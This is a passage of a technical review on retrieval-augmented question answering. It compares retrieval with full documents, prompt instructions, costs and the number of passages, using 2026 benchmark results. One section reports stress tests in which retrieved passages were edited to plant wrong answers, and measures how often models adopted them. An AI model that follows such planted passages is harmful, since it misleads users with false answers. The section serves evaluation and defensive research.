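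| Technical support (TechQA) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Personal finance (FiQA) | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| University courses (SyllabusQA) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The closest comparison with Pandey is by Misrahi and colleagues, who tested the same model, Qwen2.5-3B, at the same compression. The model lost accuracy with every search method in Pandey's pilot test, but in Misrahi and colleagues' experiments its judged score rose with retrieval from 0.49 to 0.77 on BioASQ and from 0.14 to 0.72 on SearchQA. The model can evidently use retrieved text, so the difference must come from the questions, the passages or the scoring.

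Scoring accounts for some of the difference between studies, because checking whether an answer contains the reference is much more lenient than requiring an exact match. When Misrahi and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B the gold passages for Natural Questions, 67.7% of its answers contained the reference answer. Pandey's 7B model, given oracle passages, exactly matched the reference on about 23% of all its questions.

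A side experiment in *RAG-Stress* shows that strict scoring can't fully explain Pandey's results. It put 500 trivia questions to Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, both at 4 bits, and scored them by exact match as Pandey did. The prompt asked for a short phrase only, and the text was one genuine supporting passage and three unrelated ones. The models corrected 70–73% of the questions they had got wrong without the passages, against 14.6% for Pandey's 7B model with oracle passages. Of the questions they had got right, they still answered about 86% and 88% correctly, against 58% for Pandey's model. Llama-3-8B answered 67.6% correctly without the passages, so its net gain was about 0.324 × 71 − 0.676 × 14 ≈ 14 points. Qwen3-8B started at 51.8% and gained about 29 points. The questions came from a pool filtered with an earlier Llama run, and each had a passage that stated the answer, so these figures are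 a best case for text that holds the answer. Pandey's oracle condition was meant to be the same.

Retrieval also improves answers on average when the passages come from a real search over a complete Wikipedia. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, used questions from the same two sets as Pandey and from a trivia set. Falcon3-10B read the top five passages from a BM25 search, and its answers improved on average on all three sets, by each of three measures of similarity to the reference. However, more than 30% of the HotpotQA answers got worse.

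Retrieval can raise or lower scores even within a single field. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, compared five models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten medical question sets. On open-ended BioASQ questions, Llama-3.1-8B's word-overlap score rose from 21.65 to 27.43 out of 100 when the model searched research abstracts, but fell to 19.90 when it searched a collection of patients' questions to doctors. On multiple-choice medical exams, Mistral-7B scored 75.7% without retrieval and 68.6–72.3% with it, depending on the collection. Two factors may help explain the exam result: the model already answered three-quarters of the questions correctly, which left few for retrieval to improve, and general medical text may not cover the specific detail needed to answer an exam question.

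On SyllabusQA, whether retrieval raises or lowers scores can depend on the search method. The questions concern particular university courses, and Misrahi and colleagues note that a search for how one course is graded may return the grading rules of another. Their usual search lowered both models' scores. Plain BM25 raised them, from 0.37 to 0.44 for the 1B model and from 0.40 to 0.56 for the 8B model, probably because it matches course codes exactly. The loss under the usual search also depended on the grader, since with a larger model as judge, the 8B model scored about the same with retrieval (0.31) as without it (0.30).

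The benefit of retrieval also depends on the type of question. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), retrieval helped on Natural Questions mostly when it supplied one concrete item, such as a year, a number or a name. It helped little on school mathematics problems, where the difficulty is in the reasoning.

### When the text contradicts the model

Retrieved passages can do harm by being irrelevant, but they can also contradict what the model learned in training. Suppose the training data included a press report that Harrow Pumps spent $45 million on research in 2025, while the retrieved passage, from page 63 of the annual report, gives $48 million. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict, following Xu and colleagues (2024), who distinguish it from disagreement between retrieved passages and from inconsistency within the training data.

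Early measurements of how often models follow a passage that contradicts their remembered answer vary widely. As *Three Regimes* recounts, Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the name in a passage with another and found that models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed the text 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, since swapping a name can leave the passage reading oddly. The amount of text matters too. Chen and colleagues (2022) found that models given 50 to 100 passages answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time.

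More capable models can rely on supplied text too much or too little. Sun and colleagues (2025), also cited in *Three Regimes*, found that GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it had to answer from its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which large models instead kept the answers they had learned in training despite correct evidence against them. In *M4-RAG*, larger models were harder to mislead with poor material but also less likely to correct their answers when the material was good.

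### What an instruction to trust the text changes

Builders often tell the model to answer only from the supplied passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested one model under that instruction on questions about well-known people and things. Without passages, and with a different prompt, the model was right 83.7% of the time. With passages from an ordinary search, it scored about six points lower. For most of the lost questions, the search had missed the evidence. When asked which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick had played for, the model replied that it did not have enough information. With three true but off-topic passages per question, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

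Those refusals are correct for a user who wants answers backed by a source, and the six points are lost because of that policy. Refusals also complicate comparisons. In Bal and Puhan's biomedical test, answers written without sources scored far lower for addressing the question than answers written with them. But the fixed prompt told the model not to use outside information and gave it a stock reply to use when the evidence was insufficient. The low score may partly reflect the model following that instruction, so it is a poor measure of what GPT-4o-mini knew.

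*RAG-Stress* tested how the prompt's instructions affected answers when passages had been edited to support a chosen wrong answer. Its strict prompt told the model to treat the documents as "the primary source of truth" even if they appeared mistaken. Its soft prompt let the model "prefer your own knowledge" where the documents conflicted with well-known facts. Of the questions the model answered correctly without retrieved text, the misleading rate is the percentage on which it adopted the planted answer. For example, Llama-3-8B correctly answered "Tomb Raider" without retrieved text. Given the edited passage, it kept that answer under the soft prompt but switched to "Uncharted" under the strict one.

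The main experiment covered fifteen systems and three question sets. The table shows the averages for the trivia set, along with accuracy on unedited passages.

| Systems | Accuracy, strict | Accuracy, soft | Misled, strict | Misled, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial and other large models | 90.2% | 90.3% | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models of 7–9B parameters | 79.0% | 78.5% | 37.0% | 24.5% |
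| Four models trained to search | 83.2% | 83.3% | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Across the three sets, the strict prompt raised the misleading rate by 10.9 to 13.5 points on average. The rate rose for all fifteen systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. It also rose on medical exam questions in English and Chinese. In a smaller check, rewording the two prompts changed the gap between their misleading rates by less than two points. On unedited passages, the strict prompt brought no average gain. The models trained to search were the easiest to mislead under both prompts, though the comparison can't show that the training was the cause.

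The rates are less stable than the gap between them. The side experiment with 500 trivia questions used a different selection of questions and exact matching. In it, Llama-3-8B adopted the planted answer on 64.5% of its known questions under the strict prompt and 50.5% under the soft one. Its strict rate in the main experiment was about 38%. How often a deployed system would be misled depends mostly on how often its collection contains convincing errors, and these tests supply one for every question.

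The side experiment showed no sign of the benefit one would expect from the strict prompt when the text is right and the model is wrong. On questions the models had answered wrongly without retrieved text, Llama-3-8B gave the right answer from unedited passages 70.4% of the time under the strict prompt and 72.4% under the soft one. Qwen3-8B did so 73.0% and 72.9% of the time, respectively. In many of these cases, the model probably had no firm answer of its own. A firm but outdated memory is harder to correct, and a soft prompt could cause errors there that these trivia questions would not reveal. The strict prompt is the safer choice for the Harrow report, where page 63 is the authority and the remembered press report is not.

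### Deciding question by question

Retrieval improves answers to some questions and worsens answers to others, so a system could search only when it expects a benefit. Dado and colleagues tried to predict that benefit, which they defined as the logarithm of the ratio of answer quality with retrieval to answer quality without it. They judged each predictor by its correlation with the actual benefit, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

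Predictors that used only the question and word statistics from the collection were almost useless, with correlations of about 0 to 0.1. Those based on the scores of the retrieved passages mostly reached 0.1 to 0.2. A small model trained to read the question together with the passages reached 0.45 on Natural Questions with Falcon3-10B and BM25, on one of the three quality measures. Adding the finished answers written with and without retrieval to its input raised the correlation to 0.71. This agrees with the formula, because the benefit of retrieval depends on what the model knows and what the search returned, and the wording of the question is little guide to either.

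The best predictor is the least practical, since the system must search and write two answers before choosing one. Dado and colleagues therefore trained a probe on the model's internal state after it has processed the prompt but before it writes anything. The probe's correlation was 0.53 in the same setting. Using their predictors to choose question by question gave better answers than always retrieving. But the predictors needed 24,000 training questions from each question set, and they trained the predictors that use retrieved passages separately for each combination of model, search method and question set. Someone building a system for a new collection of documents would have to gather such questions first.

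Retrieval can be worth keeping even when it slightly lowers average scores. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on the user's device. In its tests, retrieval lowered scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, by 0.01 for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 for a 33-billion-parameter model, which already held most of the answers. The assistant, which uses a small model, keeps retrieval because nurses can trace an answer to its source and the collection may contain a local protocol or a dose that the model never learned.

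## The whole document or only the top retrieved sections

When the source is a single document that fits in the context window, a builder can skip the search and send all of it. For the Harrow question, the full report always includes page 63 but adds 99 other pages, while the top three retrieved pages may leave page 63 out.

The selection cost and the length cost both start from accuracy with gold evidence, so that term cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

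accuracy with the full document − accuracy with the top sections = selection cost − length cost

The full document therefore gives more accurate answers exactly when the accuracy lost to its length is smaller than the accuracy lost by selecting sections. This follows from arithmetic, but the sizes of the two losses have to be measured by experiment, and they depend on the model, the search and the documents. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to each question separately and chooses retrieval when the two are tied because it is cheaper.

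### Nine models and four inputs

In October 2026, Sourati and colleagues published results for nine models on the 1,452 test questions of VELD-QA, under the same four conditions as the Harrow example. Another model graded each answer and gave half a mark for partly correct ones. The table gives accuracy in percent and differences in points. The length cost is the gold column minus the all-pages column. The selection cost and the last column are paired differences taken from the paper, so they can be a tenth or two away from differences calculated from the rounded scores.

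| Model | Question only | Gold pages | Top three pages | All pages | Selection cost | Length cost | All pages minus top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 | 7.5 | 20.7 | −13.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1 | 39.1 | 37.1 | 28.2 | 2.1 | 10.9 | −8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 70.5 | 51.7 | 46.1 | 18.7 | 24.4 | −5.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.5 | 64.6 | 60.8 | 56.6 | 3.9 | 8.0 | −4.1 |
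| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 14.6 | 18.0 | −3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 7.5 | 4.8 | +2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 | 6.3 | 2.3 | +4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 | 6.9 | 2.6 | +4.3 |

Gemma 3 12B did about 9 points better with the top three retrieved pages than with the full document. It lost about 2 points when it read only those pages and about 11 when it read everything. Claude Opus 5.5 did about 4 points better with the full document, losing about 3 points with it and about 7 with only the retrieved pages.

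Gemma scored only 39% when given the right pages, so it had little accuracy to lose when the search failed. Its small loss from selection therefore doesn't mean that its search was good. As a share of each model's accuracy with the right pages, Gemma lost 5% to selection and 28% to length, while Opus 5.5 lost 8% and 3%.

The length cost is below 5 points for the four models that did as well or better with the full document, and at least 8 for the other five. Selection costs don't separate the two groups this way. Grok 4.20's is lower than Opus 5.5's, yet Grok did worse with all pages. The two Gemini models lost a lot either way, and most of their selection cost came from misreading pages that the search found. GPT-5.5's lead of 0.7 points has a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.5, so the test found no difference for that model.

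The full document's advantage over retrieved pages shrinks as documents grow. On table and layout questions, GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models gained 5 to 8 points from the full document when it had up to 100 pages, but only 1.6 to 3.5 points when it was longer. Search also gets worse on long documents. ColPali, the page-search model that Sourati and colleagues paired with these three, put 88.2% of gold pages in its top three for files of at most 20 pages, but 78.9% for files of 101 to 300. Worse search should favour the full document, so the accuracy these models lose to longer input must have grown faster than the accuracy they lose when search misses pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with the full document than with retrieved pages once documents passed 20 pages, and the gap was 11.5 points above 100 pages.

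### What could move these figures

In the all-pages condition, the software sent files of up to eight pages whole, but sent longer files in batches of pages and then asked the model to merge its findings. The documents behind the table and layout questions average 102 pages, so the measured loss from length is mostly a loss from reading in batches. Batching could help, because the model reads less text at a time. It could also hurt, because the batch with the chair's letter may produce $55 million as a plausible finding, which the model then has to reject when merging. Sourati and colleagues limited the two open-weight models, Gemma and MUSE Glimmer, to 16,384 tokens per request, which capped how much of a long PDF they could read at once. MUSE Glimmer matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on the gold pages, so some of its 13-point deficit may come from that limit.

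The search system also differed between models. Six models read pages chosen by ColQwen2, which put 88.3% of gold pages in its top three on table and layout questions. The three that gained most from the full document used ColPali, which put 82.9% there. Missing a gold page lowered those three models' scores by 35 to 39 points, so ColQwen2's 5.4-point advantage would raise their scores by about 2 points on these questions, or 1.4 on the whole test. With ColQwen2, Opus 5.5's gain from the full document would probably be closer to 3 points than 4.3, and GPT-6 Astra's would be about half its current size. E5, a text search that ignores page images, found 63.3% of gold pages, which by the same estimate would add about 5 points to the loss from reading only selected pages.

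The remaining 413 questions are about charts, and each chart file has one page. All three conditions with a document supply that page, so these questions should add nothing to either loss and should pull every average difference towards zero. If so, Opus 5.5's gain on the other questions is about 6 points.

In a separate run, GPT-5.4 scored 72.3% with all pages and 74.4% with the top three. On charts it scored 6.6 points lower with all pages, but it saw the same page in both conditions, so length can't explain the gap. Sourati and colleagues describe matching prompts and page images for the gold-page and top-three conditions, so the all-pages condition may have used a different prompt. Excluding charts, GPT-5.4 did about equally well either way, scoring 3.8 points higher with the full document on tables and 2.9 points lower on layouts. If the same thing happened with the nine models in the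 table, their estimated losses from length are somewhat too high.

Newer models have also come out since the test. The drop in performance with longer input is the figure most likely to have changed, because it varied so much between the models Sourati and colleagues tested.

### What a chunk leaves out

VELD-QA specifies which document to search. In a collection, the system must also identify the document each passage came from, and chunking makes that harder. Suppose the analyst's folder holds the annual reports of Harrow and ten other pump makers. The table on page 63 is headed "Research and development" and doesn't mention Harrow, because the name is on the cover. The page's vector therefore doesn't identify the company, and a question about Harrow's research spending matches the equivalent table in every report about equally well.

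A chunk also loses its place in the document. If "they reached 91% accuracy" comes from a paper's review of earlier research, it describes other people's work, but the paragraph alone may not show that. Cross-references can also become unusable. If the table on page 63 is marked "restated, see note 14", a model with the whole report can look up the note, but a model with three pages can do so only if the search returned the note.

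Banerjee and colleagues designed their research-paper test around the loss of document identity. They used QASPER, a set of questions that experts wrote about papers on language processing. Their version, QASPER-MP, places the paper each question is about among ten others and adds a short cue to the question, either an author's surname or two or three words from the title, as in "In the Winograd Schemas paper". The full-paper condition kept the titles and section headings, while the retrieval condition supplied the three paragraphs that a search ranked highest from the same eleven papers. Because both conditions drew on the same papers, this comparison is fairer than their test on news articles.

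The table gives average grades, from 0 to 1, on the 38 answerable questions, with the retrieved paragraphs either in order of rank or grouped under the title and abstract of their paper.

| Model | Score, full papers | Score, paragraphs by rank | Score, paragraphs by paper | Declined, full papers | Declined, paragraphs by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.553 | 15.8% | 31.6% |
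| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.500 | 0.539 | 13.2% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.474 | 0.566 | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.474 | 18.4% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.487 | 0.539 | 15.8% | 39.5% |

Full papers beat the better layout by 0.05 to 0.13, but the questions were too few to establish this lead for any single model. Grouping paragraphs by paper helped four of the five models, which fits the idea that a paragraph is easier to use when its source is clear.

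Most of the difference between full papers and ranked paragraphs comes from refusals. If the search misses the right paragraph, the model sees only irrelevant text and declines to answer, which is the right response to that text but scores zero. Dividing each score by the share of questions attempted gives the average score per attempt. By that measure, three models did about as well with ranked paragraphs as with full papers. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.80 with paragraphs and 0.78 with full papers, GPT-5 scored 0.73 and 0.72, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.81 and 0.73. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 each scored about 0.11 lower per attempt with paragraphs. The comparison favors retrieval a little, because the questions a model still attempts after a search are probably the easier ones.

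The same caution helps when no answer exists. On the 12 unanswerable questions, all five models scored higher with paragraphs by rank than with full papers, by 0.08 to 0.25, equivalent to one to three questions. GPT-5 scored 0.08 with full papers, equivalent to one right response out of 12. Eleven papers contain a lot of material that resembles an answer, so a builder who switches to full documents to avoid needless refusals should check whether the model has started to answer questions it should decline.

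Banerjee and colleagues repeated the test with three open-weight models on 200 questions, 150 of them answerable. On the answerable questions, the models scored 0.07 to 0.24 higher with full papers than with the best retrieval setup. The smallest lead, 0.07 for Nemotron, is about as large as the margin of error. The models declined to answer 7–12% of these questions with full papers and 21–33% with the top three paragraphs. On the unanswerable questions, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.2 scored higher with retrieval than with full papers, but Nemotron scored lower.

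Banerjee and colleagues tested a simple way to identify which paper each paragraph came from. They added the paper's title to the paragraph before embedding it, without changing the text the model read. In the hardest search setting, which retrieved ten paragraphs from the whole collection of about 281 papers, the share of questions for which the search found all the gold evidence rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. Answer scores rose for all five models, by about 0.10 to 0.13 for four of them and 0.03 for Nemotron.

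With the titles added, the models still scored 0.04 to 0.15 lower than with eleven full papers. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that models do worse without the surrounding document, even when they are given the right paragraphs, but the experiment can't show that. The search still missed some of the evidence for 39% of questions, and it had to find the right paper among 281, while the full-paper condition offered only eleven. Missed evidence could account for the whole remaining gap.

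### How the verdict moved with the models

Researchers have disagreed about long inputs and retrieval since context windows began to grow. In 2023, when the window was the main constraint, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval meets Long Context Large Language Models*, used further training to extend the window of Llama 2 70B, which could read about 4,000 tokens. The model averaged 36.0 on seven question sets with its original window and five retrieved chunks. It averaged 36.8 with a 16,000-token window filled from the document, but this took much more computation. Retrieval still helped with a 32,000-token window, raising the average from 37.4 to 39.6, although it slightly lowered the average of the much smaller Llama 2 7B, from 28.2 to 27.6.

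Those averages combine question sets with opposite results. On QuALITY, whose stories are short enough to fit in the window, the 70B model scored 73.8 with the whole text and 69.6 with retrieved chunks. On MuSiQue, which requires connecting facts from several articles, it scored 19.1 with the full input and 26.7 with retrieval.

By July 2024 the models were better at reading long inputs, and the result had reversed. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared full texts with five chunks of 300 words. Averaged over nine question sets, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 49.7 with the full text and 37.3 with chunks, and GPT-4o scored 48.7 and 32.6. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores were much closer, at 32.1 and 30.3. It did better with chunks on two sets of books averaging 147,000 words, which were far too long for its 16,000-token window. Documents longer than the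 window have to be cut, which loses evidence just as a bad search does.

Li and colleagues also looked at the questions that retrieval could not answer and found four common causes:

- The question needs several steps, and the search for the second step depends on the answer to the first.
- The question is too general to match any particular passage, such as what a group thinks about a topic.
- The question is long and complicated, so the search model represents it badly.
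- The answer is implicit and depends on understanding the whole text, such as what caused a shadow that nobody mentions when its cause appears.

Questions like these make retrieval more likely to miss relevant sections, however well a system embeds its chunks. The Harrow question is not one of them, so retrieval is a reasonable choice for it. Finding the right sections would be much harder for a question like "Has the company become more cautious about research spending?"

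*In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (Yu, Xu and Akkiraju, 2024) replied two months later. Yu, Xu and Akkiraju retrieved far more text, in chunks of 128 tokens, and kept the chunks in the order of the original book. On 351 questions about books, Llama 3.1 70B scored 47.3 with 48,000 retrieved tokens and 34.3 without retrieval. Some of this 13-point gap must come from missing text, because the books averaged about 150,000 words, or roughly 200,000 tokens, and without retrieval the model received only 117,000 tokens on average. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had a large enough window for the books, scored 43.1 without retrieval, but the difference between that score and Llama's 47.3 may partly reflect differences between the two models.

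The two 2024 papers tested partly different things under the same name. Li and colleagues gave the models about 1,500 retrieved words, and Yu and colleagues gave up to 48,000 tokens, more than the largest window Xu and colleagues had tested. The papers agree that both the model and the amount of retrieved text matter. In VELD-QA, which always retrieves three pages, the older or smaller models did better with retrieval and the newest did better with the full document.

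### What the extra tokens cost

Even when a model does better with the full document, the gain has to be large enough to justify the price. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, measured accuracy and price together for a manufacturing safety assistant. They asked two small, cheap models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, 162 questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. In one condition, the prompt contained the manuals for all three machines, about 248,000 tokens. In the other, it contained passages retrieved by a search, about 8,400 tokens.

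Across both models, 73.1% of answers were correct with the full manuals and 65.4% with retrieved passages. Of the 324 matched pairs, 52 had a correct answer only with the full manual and 27 only with retrieval, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. This suggests that small models do not always do better with less text. The two models received the documents as plain text in a single prompt, unlike the models in VELD-QA, and this may explain some of the contrast between the results. Hamilton and colleagues did not include a gold-evidence condition, so their figures show that passage selection lowered accuracy by 7.7 points more than the length of the full manuals did, but not how much each lowered it.

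Each question cost 11.8 cents with the full manuals and 0.45 cents with retrieval. Each additional correct answer from the full manuals cost about $1.50. But the full manuals were faster than semantic search, with a median response time of 2.8 seconds compared with 4.0.

Those prices match the normal rate for input tokens, but a provider can charge much less when many questions share the same document. With prompt caching, the provider stores its computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with the same text. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, give the cost of N questions about the same text as

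cost(N) = cost of the first question + (N − 1) × cost of a cached question

where cached input gets a 90% discount from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hamilton and colleagues put the manuals in the same order every time, as caching requires. At the discounted rate, a repeat question to GPT-5.4 mini would cost about 1.9 cents, compared with 0.7 cents for retrieval. The ratio for that model would fall from about 27 to just under 3.

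For the Harrow report, at GPT-6 Astra's input price, the formula gives these totals:

| Questions about the report | Top three pages | Whole report, no caching | Whole report, cached after the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.02 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 10 | $0.21 | $7.00 | $1.33 |
| 100 | $2.10 | $70.00 | $7.63 |

Caching narrows the cost gap, but sending the cached report still costs 7 cents a question, compared with about 2 cents for three uncached pages. The retrieved pages change with each question, so they rarely benefit from the cache. With a 90% discount on cached text, the two costs are equal when the retrieved text is a tenth as long as the document, which is ten pages for Harrow. A builder who sends more than ten retrieved pages per question could send the whole cached report for less.

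Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit found that full input was cheaper for about the first ten questions on a 100,000-token text. But they compared it with a system that uses a language model to extract facts from past conversations, which is expensive to set up. Document search needs only embeddings. At the $0.02 per million tokens that Hamilton and colleagues quote, embedding the whole Harrow report costs about a seventh of a cent, so retrieval is cheaper from the first question.

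The discount also depends on timing and the order of the prompt. Caches expire, so an analyst who asks one question a week may pay full price each time. The document has to come before the question, because the provider can't reuse text that follows a change.

Price and accuracy can then be combined into the cost of each additional correct answer. Suppose the full report raises accuracy on the Harrow questions by 5 points, the low end of what GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models gained on VELD-QA documents of up to 100 pages. Without caching, the extra 68 cents a question comes to about $14 for each additional correct answer. With caching, it is about $1. An analyst checking a figure for a client might pay $14, but the operator of a free public help page might find even $1 too much.

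A system can also use both inputs. Li and colleagues proposed Self-Route, which tries retrieval first and lets the model reply "unanswerable". If it does, the system sends the full document, so a refusal caused by missed retrieval leads to a second attempt. GPT-4o scored 48.9 with Self-Route and 48.7 with full input alone, and Self-Route used 61% as many tokens. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Self-Route used 38% as many tokens as full input, but the score fell from 49.7 to 46.4. If the model declined 30% of the Harrow questions, the average cost per question without caching would be $0.02 + 0.30 × $0.70 = $0.23, about a third of the price of always sending the report.

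Self-Route does not help when the model confidently gives a wrong answer. If the search returns the chair's letter and the model replies "$55 million", nothing triggers the second step. Chen and colleagues choose the input before any search, based on the question and the document's title, type, length and opening lines, so the choice doesn't depend on a refusal. With written guidelines for the choice, Qwen3-235B picked the better input for 70% of questions, compared with about 53% when it was simply asked to choose. Chen and colleagues count a tie as a win for retrieval.

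In their tests, the full document scored strictly higher than retrieval on only 18% of questions for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and on 31–36% for Qwen3-4B. Li and colleagues likewise found that the two inputs led to identical predictions for 63% of questions, including some where both were wrong. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to choose between the two inputs, and running it costs less than 1% as much as processing a document of 100,000 tokens.

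## How many retrieved passages to include

A builder who sends retrieved passages instead of the whole document must choose k, the number of passages. Each extra passage raises the chance that the input holds all the evidence, but it also adds text that may distract the model. For the Harrow question, the best-scoring page may be the chair's letter. The top ten pages will very likely include page 63, along with nine pages the model doesn't need.

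The law of total probability gives the condition under which a larger k pays. Let C be the share of questions for which the input holds all the evidence, a the accuracy on those questions, and b the accuracy on the rest. Suppose a larger k changes C to C′ and a to a′, and leaves b as it was. Then

change in accuracy = (C′ − C) × (a′ − b) − C × (a − a′)

The first term is the gain on questions that only the larger k covers, and the second is the loss on questions that the smaller k also covers. Coverage can't fall as k grows, but it rises in smaller and smaller steps because the search ranks the most likely passages first. The best k therefore depends on how fast coverage rises, which varies widely between types of question.

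### Finding some of the evidence and finding all of it

The Harrow question needs one page, but each answerable question in MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark built from news articles, needs two to four facts from different articles. Banerjee and colleagues tested their search on all 2,255 of these questions. At k = 10, it found at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions and all of them for 19%. At k = 50, it found at least one for 98% and all of them for 57%.

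Multiplying probabilities explains most of this gap. If a search finds each fact independently with probability c, it finds all m facts with probability c^m. On a sample of 50 questions, the top ten chunks held 49.6% of the facts, so the formula predicts full coverage for 25% of two-fact questions and 12% of three-fact questions. The actual figure for the whole sample was 28%. At k = 200, the chunks held 96.3% of the facts, so the formula predicts 93% and 89%, and the actual figure was 90%.

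On the same 50 questions, Banerjee and colleagues asked three models for answers with citations at each k. The table gives percentages.

| Text supplied | Questions with every fact | GPT-5 correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct | Gemini 3 Flash correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 chunks | 14 | 58 | 42 | 38 |
| Top 10 | 28 | 60 | 48 | 44 |
| Top 25 | 44 | 64 | 62 | 46 |
| Top 50 | 58 | 72 | 70 | 64 |
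| Top 100 | 64 | 76 | 68 | 62 |
| Top 200 | 90 | 76 | 74 | 66 |
| Gold articles plus 20 others | 100 | 86 | 82 | 78 |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because only the search had to find the right articles among all 609, and the gap of 26 to 34 points at k = 10 partly reflects that difficulty. A fair test would run the search over the same two dozen or so articles, which Banerjee and colleagues leave to future work. Their search was also basic, with no re-ranker or keyword matching.

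The rows for different values of k do come from the same search, so they can be compared. Between k = 10 and k = 200, the share of questions with full coverage rose by 62 points, but accuracy rose by only 16 to 26. One reason is that the models got many questions right without all the facts. GPT-5 answered 60% correctly at k = 10, when only 28% of questions had full coverage. Many questions involve a comparison or the order of two events, and a guess between two possible answers is right half the time. The models may also have used the evidence less well when it was among 200 chunks, but these figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

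Results on 200 questions suggest that the second explanation matters for some open-weight models. Going from 10 to 200 chunks raised GLM-5.2's score from 52.5% to 74.0% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 41.5% to 52.0%. Nemotron scored 28.5% at both settings, though it reached 48.2% with the gold articles.

### Evidence that does not resemble the question

Some evidence ranks too low for any ordinary k to include it. For example, the question of who cannot eat Brandade shares no words with the line that answers it, which is about a vegan character. Banerjee and colleagues measured how much text a search must return to include all the evidence for such two-hop questions, which need an extra step of inference. The amount was about 1,900 characters for a source of 10,000 characters and over 202,000 for a source of 1 million.

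Both amounts are about a fifth of the source. The evidence ranked roughly a fifth of the way down at every length, so k had to grow in proportion to the document. Retrieving that much saves little over sending everything, and a fixed k that works on short documents will fail on long ones. Direct questions about the same line needed far less text. The test asked indirect questions about sentences hidden in assembled book extracts, and few real questions are that indirect. But an analyst's question about whether Harrow has become more cautious is closer to the Brandade question than to the research-spending one.

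### Where accuracy stops rising

The most detailed test of different amounts of retrieved text is in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, by Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025). They split books averaging 184,000 tokens into chunks of at most 100 tokens, filled budgets of 1,500 to 40,000 tokens with the best-scoring chunks, and asked 229 multiple-choice questions. The table gives accuracy with the chunks in book order, which was higher than with chunks in similarity order at every budget from 5,000 tokens up.

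| Retrieved tokens | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 75.6% | 68.9% |
| 5,000 | 85.9% | 78.9% |
| 10,000 | 90.0% | 84.1% |
| 20,000 | 91.4% | 83.6% |
| 30,000 | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| 40,000 | 91.9% | 81.6% |

GPT-4o's performance levelled off near 30,000 tokens, or about 300 chunks. It dropped by less than three questions out of 229 between there and 40,000 tokens, so the result is better described as a plateau than a peak. The smaller model did best at 10,000 tokens and slightly worse at each step after that. The best amount of retrieved text therefore differed threefold between two models from the same company reading the same chunks.

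Laitenberger and colleagues did not test the full books as input because they were too long for GPT-4o's window. They did test full documents on QuALITY, a set of 2,086 questions about documents of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o scored 91.2% with the whole document, higher than with any selection of passages. The best selection, with a budget of 8,000 tokens, scored 90.4%, but most of the documents were shorter than that, so the two inputs were nearly the same. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, which could not hold the longer documents, GPT-4o scored 88.9%. GPT-4o mini did about equally well with the full document (81.0%) and the 8,000-token budget (81.2%).

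GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer sweeps mostly agree that accuracy flattens, but at very different depths:

- Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, sent page images from long PDF files to the model. Accuracy peaked near ten pages, and five pages gave most of the gain for about half the tokens.
- *According to Me* (2026) tested questions about a person's stored memories with the small model Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy barely moved between k = 2 and k = 20.
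- *AuthTrace* (2026) used collections of writing by a single author, where many passages are on similar themes. Going from 5 to 10 to 15 chunks lowered the share of useful passages, but answers kept improving.

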